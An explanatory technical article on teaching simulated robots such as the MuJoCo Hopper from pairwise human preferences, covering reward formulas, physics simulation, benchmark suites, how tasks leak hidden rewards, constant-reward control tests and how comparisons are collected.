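# Teaching simulated robots without a reward function, and judging whether they succeeded

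## Background: simulated robots, rewards and learning without one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. For a simulated robot, a programmer usually writes the formula for the reward before training begins. Preference-based reinforcement learning doesn't need this formula. Instead, a person, or sometimes another model, repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of the robot's behaviour, and those choices guide the training. This approach suits behaviour that people recognise on sight but struggle to express in code, such as a backflip or a particular driving style.

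A programmed reward also measures how well the robot is doing, so without one, somebody has to find another way to decide whether the robot has learned what they wanted.

### The Hopper and its reward

A standard test robot is the Hopper, a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, joined by three hinges. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The *Hopper* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, lists the eleven numbers the robot observes: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. The robot outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque (turning force) at each hinge. Each action lasts 0.008 seconds, so the robot chooses new torques 125 times a second.

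The policy is the function that turns the eleven observations into three torques. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. An episode is one run of the simulation from a starting state to its end. The Hopper begins each episode upright, with a small random disturbance. By default the episode ends after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, but it ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way.

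While the robot stays within those limits, its reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_1, a_2, a_3$ are the three torques. The 1 is a bonus for staying up, and the last term is a small charge for effort. The sum of these rewards over an episode is the return. A Hopper that stands still for the full eight seconds collects about 1,000. One that averages two metres per second without falling collects about 3,000, and one that topples after half a second gets roughly 60.

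Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $T$ is the length of the episode. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1.) The weights start out random, so at first the Hopper just collapses. A typical algorithm runs a batch of episodes, works out which actions came before better-than-usual returns, changes the weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats this many times over. No part of the procedure contains a description of hopping. Hopping appears because policies that hop collect more reward than policies that shuffle or fall.

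The best behaviour depends on the reward formula. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* uses the same robot but has separate rewards for moving forward and jumping high, plus a penalty for effort. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 on the three reproduce the ordinary task. Swapping the first two weights would train the robot to jump high instead.

### Why some rewards are hard to write

A reward for moving right is easy to write because the simulator already tracks the torso's position. The reward is the change in that position divided by the time elapsed. No single quantity in the simulator corresponds to a backflip, which requires the robot to leave the ground, turn a full circle backwards, land on its foot and stay up. A reward for completed flips alone would be useless at the start, since a random policy will almost never complete one. The programmer therefore has to add credit for partial progress,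 and each addition can encourage the wrong behavior. Credit for spinning might produce a robot that rolls along the floor, and credit for height might produce one that only jumps.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI's staff did write a reward for it in two hours, but found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one they had trained from human choices. The standard Hopper task also prevents a flip, because by default it ends the episode when the torso tilts past 0.2 radians, which happens almost immediately in a flip.

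Rewards are harder to write for household tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which are examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function that would be. With a simple approximation, the robot will often score well without doing what its designers intended. Choosing numerical values for a reward can also be difficult. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Programming by Feedback* that in medical applications a programmer has to assign a numerical value to the death of a patient. Any value is fairly arbitrary, and only trial and error shows how it affects the best policy.

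An obvious alternative is to show the robot what to do. Imitation learning copies a demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain it. Both need someone who can perform the task with the robot's body. Nobody can steer a Hopper by picking three torques 125 times a second, and Christiano and colleagues note that demonstration is a problem more generally for robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, encountered the same problem in swarm robotics, where many small robots work together. A person can hardly play the part of one robot in a swarm, and usually doesn't even know what one robot should do, because the goal is defined for the swarm as a whole.

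A person can also teach a robot by judging its attempts. *Programming by Feedback* orders teaching methods by how much expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution and then correcting the robot's own attempt. Ranking two attempts requires the least.

### What "reward-free" means

In this line of work, "reward-free" means that the learner receives no programmed reward. Usually, the training program instead fits a reward to people's judgments, and the policy then trains on this learned reward in the ordinary way. Some methods skip the fitting. *SP3O* (2026), for example, trains a policy directly from preferences between clips, without a reward model.

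In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) use the same phrase for a different setting, in which the learner first explores with no goal and then computes good policies for whatever reward functions it is given. Unsupervised skill discovery is another approach. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots only to behave in ways that a classifier could tell apart, and a two-legged robot learned to do flips even though the training did not specify them.

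### Preference learning on small problems

The first preference-based systems for robots were small, and one was meant to avoid simulators. Akrour and colleagues argued in 2011 that the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows quickly with the swarm's size, and that cheap robots differ too much from one another for the simulation to be accurate. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program then fits an estimate of the return to the rankings and uses it to generate the next policy. They tested this on one robot finding a target in a maze and on two robots that had to move in step.

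The fitted estimate was simple. The program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each demonstration by a vector $u$, the fraction of time that the robot spent in each cluster. The estimated value of a demonstration was a weighted sum, $J(u) = w \cdot u$. For every pair in which the expert preferred $u_b$ to $u_a$, the program looked for weights satisfying

$$w \cdot u_b - w \cdot u_a \ge 1 - \xi, \qquad \xi \ge 0$$

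while keeping both the weights and the slack terms $\xi$ small. The slack leaves room for rankings that no set of weights can fully satisfy.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a way of choosing what to show the expert next. Many weight vectors fit a handful of rankings. For each candidate demonstration, the ideal criterion averages over all of those vectors the value of the candidate or of the best demonstration so far, whichever is higher:

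$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w \cdot u_{\text{new}},\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\right]$$

The algorithm uses an approximation of this that takes less computation, and shows the expert the candidate with the highest score. It was tested on the mountain car, an underpowered vehicle that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose over twelve months. About 15 rankings were enough for each. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from a full expert demonstration, needed two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on the mountain car. So a demonstration is more useful than a ranking when somebody can provide one. A program played the expert in both tests, so they did not measure how well the method works when a real person ranks inconsistently.

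Ranking whole demonstrations is also slow work. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short clips instead, in pairs that began from the same state. They assumed that the expert has some target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would have done. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the distances of two clips from the target behaviour, the expert picks clip $i$ with probability

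$$\Phi\left(\frac{d_j - d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the answers are. Two clips at nearly the same distance give a near coin-toss. The program inferred the target policy directly from the answers, without fitting a reward.

Wilson and colleagues used four tasks: the mountain car, a two-link swinging robot, a pole balanced on a cart and a bicycle. Selecting the comparisons carefully made a large difference in some of them. On the mountain car, it took more than 500 random comparisons to match 50 selected ones. The expert was again a program. The tasks had reward functions, but Wilson and colleagues hid them from the learner and used them only to score the finished policies. Later work relies heavily on such a hidden reward.

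Every short clip had to start with the bicycle close to balance, because most positions lead to a crash whatever the rider does, and clips from those positions show almost nothing about the policy. Akrour and colleagues objected in 2014 that choosing such starting points takes a fair amount of prior knowledge about the task. They conceded that their own long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely, and they built a model of the expert's mistakes into the learner. In tests, simulated users made more mistakes when the learner's estimate of their competence was too low, because the learner improved more slowly and kept presenting poor demonstrations that were hard to rank. The same method taught a Nao, a real humanoid robot, to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, in 10 to 24 interactions, depending on how finely the experimenters divided up its possible states.

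None of this carried over easily to a robot like the Hopper or anything more complicated. According to the review of the field in *SP3O*, many of the early methods assumed a short list of possible states and actions, a policy of a restricted form, or full knowledge of how the environment responds. Hand-made features were also common.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, removed most of those assumptions. They used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, with no hand-made features, and applied them to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Most of their human teachers were contractors with no expertise in the method.

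A deep network may need hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, which is too much for anyone to watch and grade. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1 per cent of it and used a reward function learned from those judgments to score the rest.

The system has three parts:

1. **Acting.** The policy runs in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the learned reward.
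2. **Comparing.** A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, calls a tie, or answers that the two are impossible to compare.
3. **Fitting.** A second network, the learned reward, adjusts its weights so that the clips people preferred get higher totals, according to a formula that turns the difference between two totals into a probability.

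All three processes run at the same time. New behaviour provides new clips to compare, the comparisons change the reward, and the changed reward changes the policy. A reward fitted only to clips of an untrained Hopper flailing is a poor guide once the robot can jump, so the processes keep running together even though a single pass would be simpler.

The short clips used in the 2017 experiments came from Wilson's approach, but the two clips in a pair no longer had to begin from the same state. This makes some comparisons awkward, since one robot may be in mid-air while the other is lying on the ground, but the experimenter doesn't have to find suitable starting points. Clips also saved time. The 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as many hours of human work.

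Research on the approach continues, still largely in simulation. *PAWS* (2026) presents a method for simulated walking and object handling that also aims to reduce the need for hand-designed rewards. It warns that the learner can inherit biases from the people who make the choices.

### Two ways to tell whether it worked

Christiano and colleagues also describe two kinds of evaluation. The quantitative kind applies when the task has a known reward $r$ that the experimenter has hidden from the learner. If the teacher prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward under $r$, then a policy trained on those preferences should also earn a high return under $r$, ideally almost as high as a policy trained on $r$ directly.

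Qualitative evaluation is for tasks without such a reward. The experimenter states the goal in plain language, asks a person to judge how well the robot's behaviour fulfils it, and publishes videos for readers to check. This is weaker evidence, but Christiano and colleagues say these are the tasks where the method would be of practical use. If a good reward already exists, there is little reason to collect comparisons. High returns on benchmark tasks are a reason to trust the method in general, but a person still has to watch a particular backflip to judge whether it is any good.

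## Choosing a simulated task and removing its reward

A preference-learning experiment starts with a simulator, a robot and a task. Most ready-made tasks come with a reward, which the experimenter has to hide from the learner. Deleting the reward is often not enough, because other parts of the task can reveal the goal. The robot can then score well while learning very little from people's comparisons.

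### One time step in MuJoCo

A physics engine uses the positions and velocities of a set of bodies to compute where they will be a moment later. For the Hopper, that moment is 0.002 seconds. The Farama Foundation's version runs four of these steps for every action, so an eight-second episode takes 4,000 physics steps.

MuJoCo describes a robot by its joints. The Hopper has six position coordinates: the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, and the angles of the three hinges. The thigh can't come loose from the torso, because no coordinate would describe that. If $q$ is the list of positions and $v$ the list of velocities, MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the manual on the engine's mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

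$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q, v) = \tau + J(q)^{T} f$$

The matrix $M$ holds the robot's inertia, including how swinging one joint moves the others. The term $c$ includes gravity and the forces that come from rotation, and $\tau$ includes the torques from the motors and from any springs and dampers in the joints. The contact forces are $f$, and $J^T$ converts them into forces on the joints.

In each time step, MuJoCo does roughly the following:

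1. It places every body in space from the joint positions and computes $M$.
2. It looks for bodies that are touching, such as the foot and the floor.
3. It computes $c$ from the velocities and $\tau$ from the policy's action.
4. It solves for the contact forces $f$, which gives the acceleration $\dot v = M^{-1}(\tau + J^T f - c)$.
5. It uses the acceleration to update the velocities and positions.

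The last step is called integration. A simple version, for a time step of length $h$, is

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\dot v_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

A Hopper that starts to fall from rest gains about 0.02 metres per second in the first 0.002 seconds and drops 0.04 millimetres. MuJoCo also offers more complex integrators that stay stable in harder cases, such as stiff springs or fast-spinning bodies. With any integrator, too long a time step makes the simulation unstable, and too short a step wastes computing time.

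The fourth step, finding the contact forces, is the difficult one. Many engines treat surfaces as perfectly hard, so a contact can push only while the two bodies are not moving apart. With friction included, that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo instead lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart. This soft contact makes the calculation a convex optimisation problem, where a solver can't get stuck in a second-best answer. For typical robots, ten passes of a simple solver come close enough to the exact solution. As a result of soft contact, the Hopper's foot sinks a little into the floor, and an object has to rise slightly before it can slide. MuJoCo's developers argue that real materials also deform under load, although simulated landings still differ from those of real robots.

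The simulation is deterministic, so the same state and torques produce the same next state. However, MuJoCo guarantees this only within one version of the software on one type of machine, and contacts quickly magnify tiny numerical differences. If an experimenter stores clips for people to compare by saving only the starting state and the torques, a replay after a software update might show the robot falling when it originally landed safely. Saving the positions or the video avoids this problem.

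### Running thousands of copies

The original MuJoCo runs on the main processor and is designed to finish a single step quickly. Training needs a very large number of steps, and the neural networks usually run on a graphics processor, so moving data between the two processors can take up much of the training time.

Two newer versions put the physics on the graphics processor as well. MJX is built on JAX, a numerical computing library, and also runs on Google's AI chips. MuJoCo Warp, which Google DeepMind and NVIDIA develop together, is specific to NVIDIA hardware. According to MuJoCo's documentation, it scales better than MJX on nearly every workload, particularly complicated scenes. A single step takes longer than on the main processor, but the program simulates many copies of the scene at once. It handles a single large connected mechanism less well if the mechanism has more than about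 60 degrees of freedom. MJX's advantage is that JAX can differentiate through the physics automatically.

Researchers often use these engines through a toolkit that supplies robots, tasks and training code. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list MuJoCo Playground and NVIDIA's Isaac Lab as toolkits that include MuJoCo Warp. MuJoCo Playground includes it through MJX, and Isaac Lab includes it through another engine called Newton.

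The faster simulators shorten repeated runs and control experiments in preference learning, but people still take just as long to compare clips. If 2,048 Hoppers each complete one eight-second episode, they produce about four and a half hours of behaviour. A person can compare only a tiny part of that, so the choice of clips matters more as simulation gets faster.

Running many simulations at once can also introduce physics errors. MuJoCo Warp reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts, and a scene that exceeds it behaves unpredictably. The program records these overflows, but somebody has to check the record. A limit that is more than enough for a walking robot could be too small for one tumbling across the floor.

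### The main task families

Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots include the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and the Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. Each robot is scored by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. The return has no fixed maximum, and its scale differs between robots. The Farama Foundation gives a threshold of 3,800 for the Hopper, roughly the return at which the task counts as learned.

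The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same physics engine but scores tasks more uniformly. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000 for every robot. This makes returns easier to average across tasks. The suite has its own Hopper, and the reward for its hopping task multiplies a term for standing by a term for speed, so a Hopper that stands still gets no reward.

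These differences affect research conclusions. *Can we hop in general* (2024) compared several kinds of learning algorithm on different implementations of the Hopper and found that insights from one implementation did not carry over to another. Anyone who claims that one method beats another "on Hopper" therefore needs to specify the implementation.

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, such as closing a door or moving an object to a target. The policy outputs four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. The score is the success rate, the share of episodes that pass a programmed test. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reaches roughly 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks when it trains on one task at a time with the newer rewards. Training a single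 policy for all 50 is much harder, and the better methods in their tests solve around two-thirds.

Newer suites have more complicated robots and scenes. RLBench covers a range of tasks for a robot arm, and ManiSkill3 runs manipulation tasks on graphics processors. HumanoidBench, from 2024, has 27 walking and object-handling tasks for a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands. MuJoCo Playground also includes humanoids and four-legged robots. Their tasks are closer to what people eventually want robots to do, but they're a risky first test of preference learning. If an ordinary algorithm can't solve a task with the programmed reward, failure with a learned reward is weak evidence that the comparisons were at fault.

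| Question | Suitable task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Can comparisons replace a known reward? | Control Suite, or a Gymnasium robot with fixed-length episodes | Return under the hidden reward |
| Can the robot complete a definite job? | Meta-World | Success rate |
| Can people teach a movement that has no reward? | Gymnasium's Hopper, without its reward and its rule about falling | Human judgment |
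| Does a method work on more complicated bodies? | ManiSkill3 or HumanoidBench, once the programmed reward is known to work | Success rate or return |

### Meta-World's two rewards

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Meta-World's original rewards, now called V1, all came from one function for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. The function guided the hand through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, grip, lift high enough to clear any walls, move over the goal and lower the object. For the other tasks, the developers removed unneeded steps.

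This caused trouble early on. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) suggested that the scale of the rewards might explain some inconsistent results, and reported that the benchmark's maintainers were rewriting them. The new rewards, V2, measure how close the robot is to meeting certain conditions, such as having the object in its gripper. In the pick-and-place task, the original V1 rewards range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 rewards range from 0 to 10.

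V2 then overwrote V1, and researchers continued to compare new results with old ones. McLean and colleagues reran several methods on both versions, with ten seeds each. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for three methods that train one policy on ten tasks:

| Method | Earlier published figure | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
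| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The published result for Soft Modularization used the V1 reward, while those for MOORE and PaCo used V2. Soft Modularization therefore looked like the weakest of the three by almost 14 points. With the same V2 reward, it is slightly ahead of MOORE and well ahead of PaCo, so the apparent progress came largely from the change of reward.

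McLean and colleagues think V2 is easier because its rewards have similar scales across tasks. The algorithms they tested train a network to predict future returns, and those predictions were much less accurate under V1. But MAML, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task, did about equally well on both versions.

The reward version matters for preference learning even when the final score is a success rate. A scripted teacher picks the clip with the higher hidden reward, so under V1 it favours clips that follow the programmed sequence of hand movements. V2 was meant to avoid rewarding movements that the success test doesn't require, so a V1 teacher and a V2 teacher can disagree about the same pair of clips. For some V1 tasks, training on the reward never produced a high success rate, so a robot that learned the V1 teacher's preferences perfectly could still fail. The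 2025 release of Meta-World lets users select either version by name, and McLean and colleagues recommend rerunning older methods instead of copying their published numbers.

### What the Hopper's points measure

The three terms of the Hopper's standard reward contribute very different amounts to the score. The survival bonus, for staying up, adds at most 1,000 points per episode.

Because the forward term is a speed and each action lasts 0.008 seconds, every metre travelled is worth $1/0.008 = 125$ points, however quickly the robot covers it. The effort charge hardly counts: even with every motor at its limit, it comes to 3 points per episode. The return is therefore very nearly

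$$R \approx N + 125\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that the robot stays up and $d$ is the distance travelled in metres.

A Hopper that stands still ($N = 1000$, $d = 0$) collects 1,000 points, 26 per cent of the 3,800 threshold. To reach the threshold, it has to cover about 22 metres in eight seconds, an average of 2.8 metres per second. A Hopper that runs at this speed but falls after two seconds collects only $250 + 125 \times 5.6 = 950$ points, less than the one that stands still.

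So a return of about 1,000 could come from a motionless robot or from a fast one that falls over. Gymnasium reports the reward terms separately, and publishing them with the return would distinguish the two. Before comparing methods, an experimenter can also subtract the 1,000 points earned by standing still. A return of 2,000 is 53 per cent of the threshold, but only 36 per cent once those points are subtracted from both.

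### How the task reveals a hidden goal

Suppose the experimenter hides this reward but leaves the rest of the task alone. The episode still ends when the Hopper falls. Suppose also that the learned reward is useless and gives the same number $c$ at every step. An episode of $T$ steps then has the return

$$R = cT$$

If $c$ is positive, the best policy stays upright to make the episode last as long as possible. The robot can then collect about 1,000 points under the hidden reward without learning anything from comparisons. If $c$ is negative, the best policy falls over immediately. In tasks where the episode ends on success, the opposite sign helps. The mountain car's episode ends at the top of the hill, so a constant negative reward teaches it to get there quickly.

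The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, notes that in the mountain car and pole-balancing tasks the learner needs to find only one bit of information, the sign of the reward. Success on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a method could learn a complicated goal.

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine whether longer episodes earn more reward. If a constant $b$ is added to the learned reward at every step, the totals for two clips of $k$ steps both rise by $kb$, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the predicted choice. But the return of an episode of $T$ steps changes by $bT$. If $T$ depends on when the robot falls, this arbitrary constant can determine whether the robot learns to stand up or to collapse. If every episode has the same length, $bT$ is the same for every policy and doesn't affect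 which one is best.

Some algorithms are biased towards either positive or negative rewards before they see any data. One example is GAIL, an imitation method that trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's. The documentation for the imitation library cites a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues that GAIL can reach a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations. On a task that rewards survival, such a bias could make an algorithm appear better than one that learns more.

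The survival bonus makes the leak more misleading. The robot learns to stay up because falling ends the episode, and the bonus then raises its score for staying up.

Many video games leak the reward more directly by showing the score on the screen. A reward network that receives the image can learn to read the score instead of learning which events in the game are good. The robot equivalent would be an observation that includes the reward or something very close to it.

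### Closing the leaks

Christiano and colleagues changed their benchmark tasks for this reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave the robots fixed-length episodes and replaced the rule that ended an episode after a fall with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the robot had to learn about from comparisons. They also removed the penalty for large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque.

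In all seven Atari games, they covered the score and a few other displays, such as Enduro's speedometer, with black rectangles. They also stopped telling the learner when it had lost a life or a game had ended. The game still restarted, but to the learner it looked like one continuous episode.

These changes have drawbacks. A fixed-length episode continues after the Hopper has fallen, so early in training much of the recorded behaviour shows the robot lying on the floor. Ending episodes early speeds up training by removing this material. The changes also alter the hidden reward, so a return from one of the 2017 tasks is not directly comparable with a published return for the standard Hopper. The fair comparison is with a policy trained on the same modified reward.

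In the current Gymnasium Hopper, two settings have much the same effect. Setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false keeps the episode running after a fall, and setting `ctrl_cost_weight` to zero removes the effort penalty. The robot then loses its survival bonus for every step it spends outside the permitted range, so the bonus works like the 2017 penalty. For a backflip, this bonus is no use even as a hidden score, because the robot loses it whenever its torso tilts far.

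Adam Gleave, Pedro Freire, Steven Wang and Sam Toyer built seals (2020), a set of tasks for testing methods that learn a goal from people. It includes small diagnostic tasks that each test one ability, and "renovated" versions of common benchmarks with the leaks removed. The renovated tasks also make sure the observations contain everything needed to compute the reward. Otherwise, a learner could fail because the goal depends on something it can't observe.

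According to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari versions have constant-length episodes, but most still show the score, so an experimenter has to cover it.

The imitation library, a sister project, raises an error by default if a user runs the 2017 preference method on a task with variable-length episodes. Its documentation allows some exceptions. For example, if a robot hand is learning to solve a Rubik's cube, ending the episode when the robot falls over reveals very little about the cube, although the researcher should still disclose this termination rule.

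### Training on a constant reward

An experimenter can check for missed leaks by training the policy in the usual way, but with the learned reward replaced by zero or some other constant, and scoring the result under the hidden reward. This requires no comparisons. If the policy still scores well, a high score on that task isn't evidence that the learned reward is any good. Both a positive and a negative constant are worth trying, since either sign might happen to suit the task.

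Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this test for offline reinforcement learning, where the policy trains only on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without acting in the simulator. They used D4RL, a widely used collection of such recordings, and replaced the rewards with either zeros or the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over three seeds. The second word in each name describes the maze or the quality of the policy that produced the recordings.

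| Dataset | True reward | Constant (average) | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Maze, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

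On the Hopper and Half-Cheetah datasets in the table, the constant reward did about as well as the true one. The main reason is that many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. The one behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, trains the policy to copy each recorded action with a weight of

$$w = \exp(A/\beta)$$

where $A$ is how much better the action turned out than expected, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that matters. If every reward is zero, $A$ is zero and every action gets the same weight. The policy then simply copies the data, which works well if the robot in the recordings was already doing the task.

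Copying doesn't explain the first row, where the recordings came from a random policy. Zero reward gave 29 points there, but a constant reward gave 130, slightly more than the true reward. This is probably because episodes can end early, so a constant positive reward favours recordings in which the Hopper stayed up longer, while zero reward doesn't. A constant reward beat zero reward on all five Hopper datasets that Shin and colleagues tested, but on only three of five for the Half-Cheetah, whose episodes have a fixed length. The termination leak would produce this pattern, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

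In the mazes, by contrast, a policy trained without the true reward did little or no better than a random one. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to many randomly chosen places, so copying them doesn't take the ball to the task's one target.

Shin and colleagues turned the test into a measure of how much a task depends on its reward. If $G$ is the score with the true reward, and $H$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest of the other three scores, the degradation is

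$$D = \frac{\max(G - H,\, 0)}{G - L} \times 100\%$$

They kept tasks with a degradation of about 20 per cent or more for their main experiments. The degradation was about 87 and 86 per cent on the two mazes and 58 per cent on a traffic-merging task. The mazes are much better tests than two other tasks that only just qualified. Half-Cheetah with random recordings had a degradation of exactly 20.0 per cent, but even the true reward produced a return of only 11 there, compared with over 4,000 on the medium data. A kitchen task had a degradation of 25 per cent, but its scores with the true and constant rewards differ by at most a tenth of a point.

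The control changes how to interpret their preference-learning results. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is training on the true reward, a reward learned from scripted comparisons scored 93.6 on the medium Hopper dataset, while the constant reward scored about 104. On the U-shaped maze, the learned reward scored 93.5 and the constant reward only about 13. Only the maze result therefore shows that the comparisons taught the policy something.

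Shin and colleagues also designed tasks where copying the recordings would not be enough. One uses a cart with a pole attached, normally a balancing task that ends when the pole falls. They let every episode run for 200 steps, recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour, and used preferences to teach three goals from the same recordings. They scored each result by counting the steps on which the cart was in view and the pole was moving or balancing as intended. Balancing rose from an average of 23 steps in the recordings to 111 after training, clockwise spinning from 71 to 128, and anticlockwise spinning from 72 to 190. No single constant reward could have produced all three behaviours, because only the preferences differed between them.

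## Collecting comparisons

Once the task no longer reveals its goal, the robot has to learn it from the comparisons. The experimenter has to decide how long the clips should be, what the teacher should look for and which answers to allow. The experimenter also has to choose which pairs of clips to show, when to show them and how many answers to collect.

### How long a clip should be

The robot clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* lasted 1.5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest length at which the time people took to compare clips grew roughly in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so shortening the clips further saved little time.

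In tests on the robot tasks, single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the performance of clips. A still picture of a Hopper in mid-air doesn't show whether it is moving left or right. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame, so it isn't worth making clips ever longer.

The best clip length also depends on the task. In the Atari game Q*bert, the policy trained on people's answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. For a flip, the teacher can't judge the landing if the clip stops before it.

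### Written instructions

The contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what the clip shows. They also received a short criterion for each robot.

For the Hopper, the first priority was moving the robot's centre, which the instructions defined as the joint nearest the pointed end, to the right. Moving left was worse than not moving. If two clips were roughly equal on this, the one with the higher centre won. For the Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and failing that, having a higher centre. If both Ants were upright, or neither was, the one moving faster to the right won.

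These instructions are good models for a written criterion because they refer to things a person can see in a video and rank the goals. Without that ranking, one person might favour a fast Ant that is tipping over while another favours a slow, steady one. The instructions for the Reacher, a simple robot arm, also covered changes during the clip. An arm that spent part of the clip near its target and part far away ranked below one that stayed at a moderate distance throughout.

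Writing the criterion people judge by is a form of reward design. On the Ant, people's answers produced a better policy than a scripted teacher's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer upright robots. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore need to use the same wording in the instructions.

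Instructions may not be enough for a large group of teachers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They tested their procedure on clips of a simulated left turn in traffic, which experts had also judged. Adding five worked examples to the task description raised the workers' agreement with the experts, and adding a filter raised it further, to 98 per cent. The filter mixes in some pairs that experts have already answered and discards labels that fall below an accuracy threshold. Some of the gain therefore comes from removing people who disagreed. That makes sense when a task has a right answer, but for a question of style it could remove legitimate differences in taste.

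### Which answers to allow

When a contractor in 2017 answered "tie" instead of picking a clip, the program recorded half a vote for each clip. If the contractor answered "can't tell", the program discarded the pair. A tie is useful because it indicates that the two clips should get similar totals.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of numerical scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them. They also tested both formats with error-free answers from a program, which scored each clip by giving the exact total of its hidden reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, even though an exact score contains more information. This is probably because the rewards vary a lot in size, which makes the scores hard to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently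 better.

Yuan and colleagues' platform accepts several other kinds of answer. Teachers can rate a clip as good, average or bad, draw boxes around important objects, or mark key moments. They can also compare two clips on several attributes separately. For a walking robot, the attributes were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The resulting policy could change its speed and height during a run when the experimenters changed the targets. This extra control requires more work from the teacher, who has to give five answers for each pair.

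### Which pairs to show

The simplest method is to pick pairs at random. The 2017 system instead looked for pairs on which its reward networks disagreed. It trained three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. If $p_m$ is network $m$'s predicted probability that the first clip will win, and $\bar p$ is the average of the three predictions, the system chose the pairs with the largest variance:

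$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

If three networks predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a pair, the variance is about 0.11, and either answer will count against at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the system skips the pair. Another method, entropy sampling, uses one network and picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50, so it would rank the second pair first.

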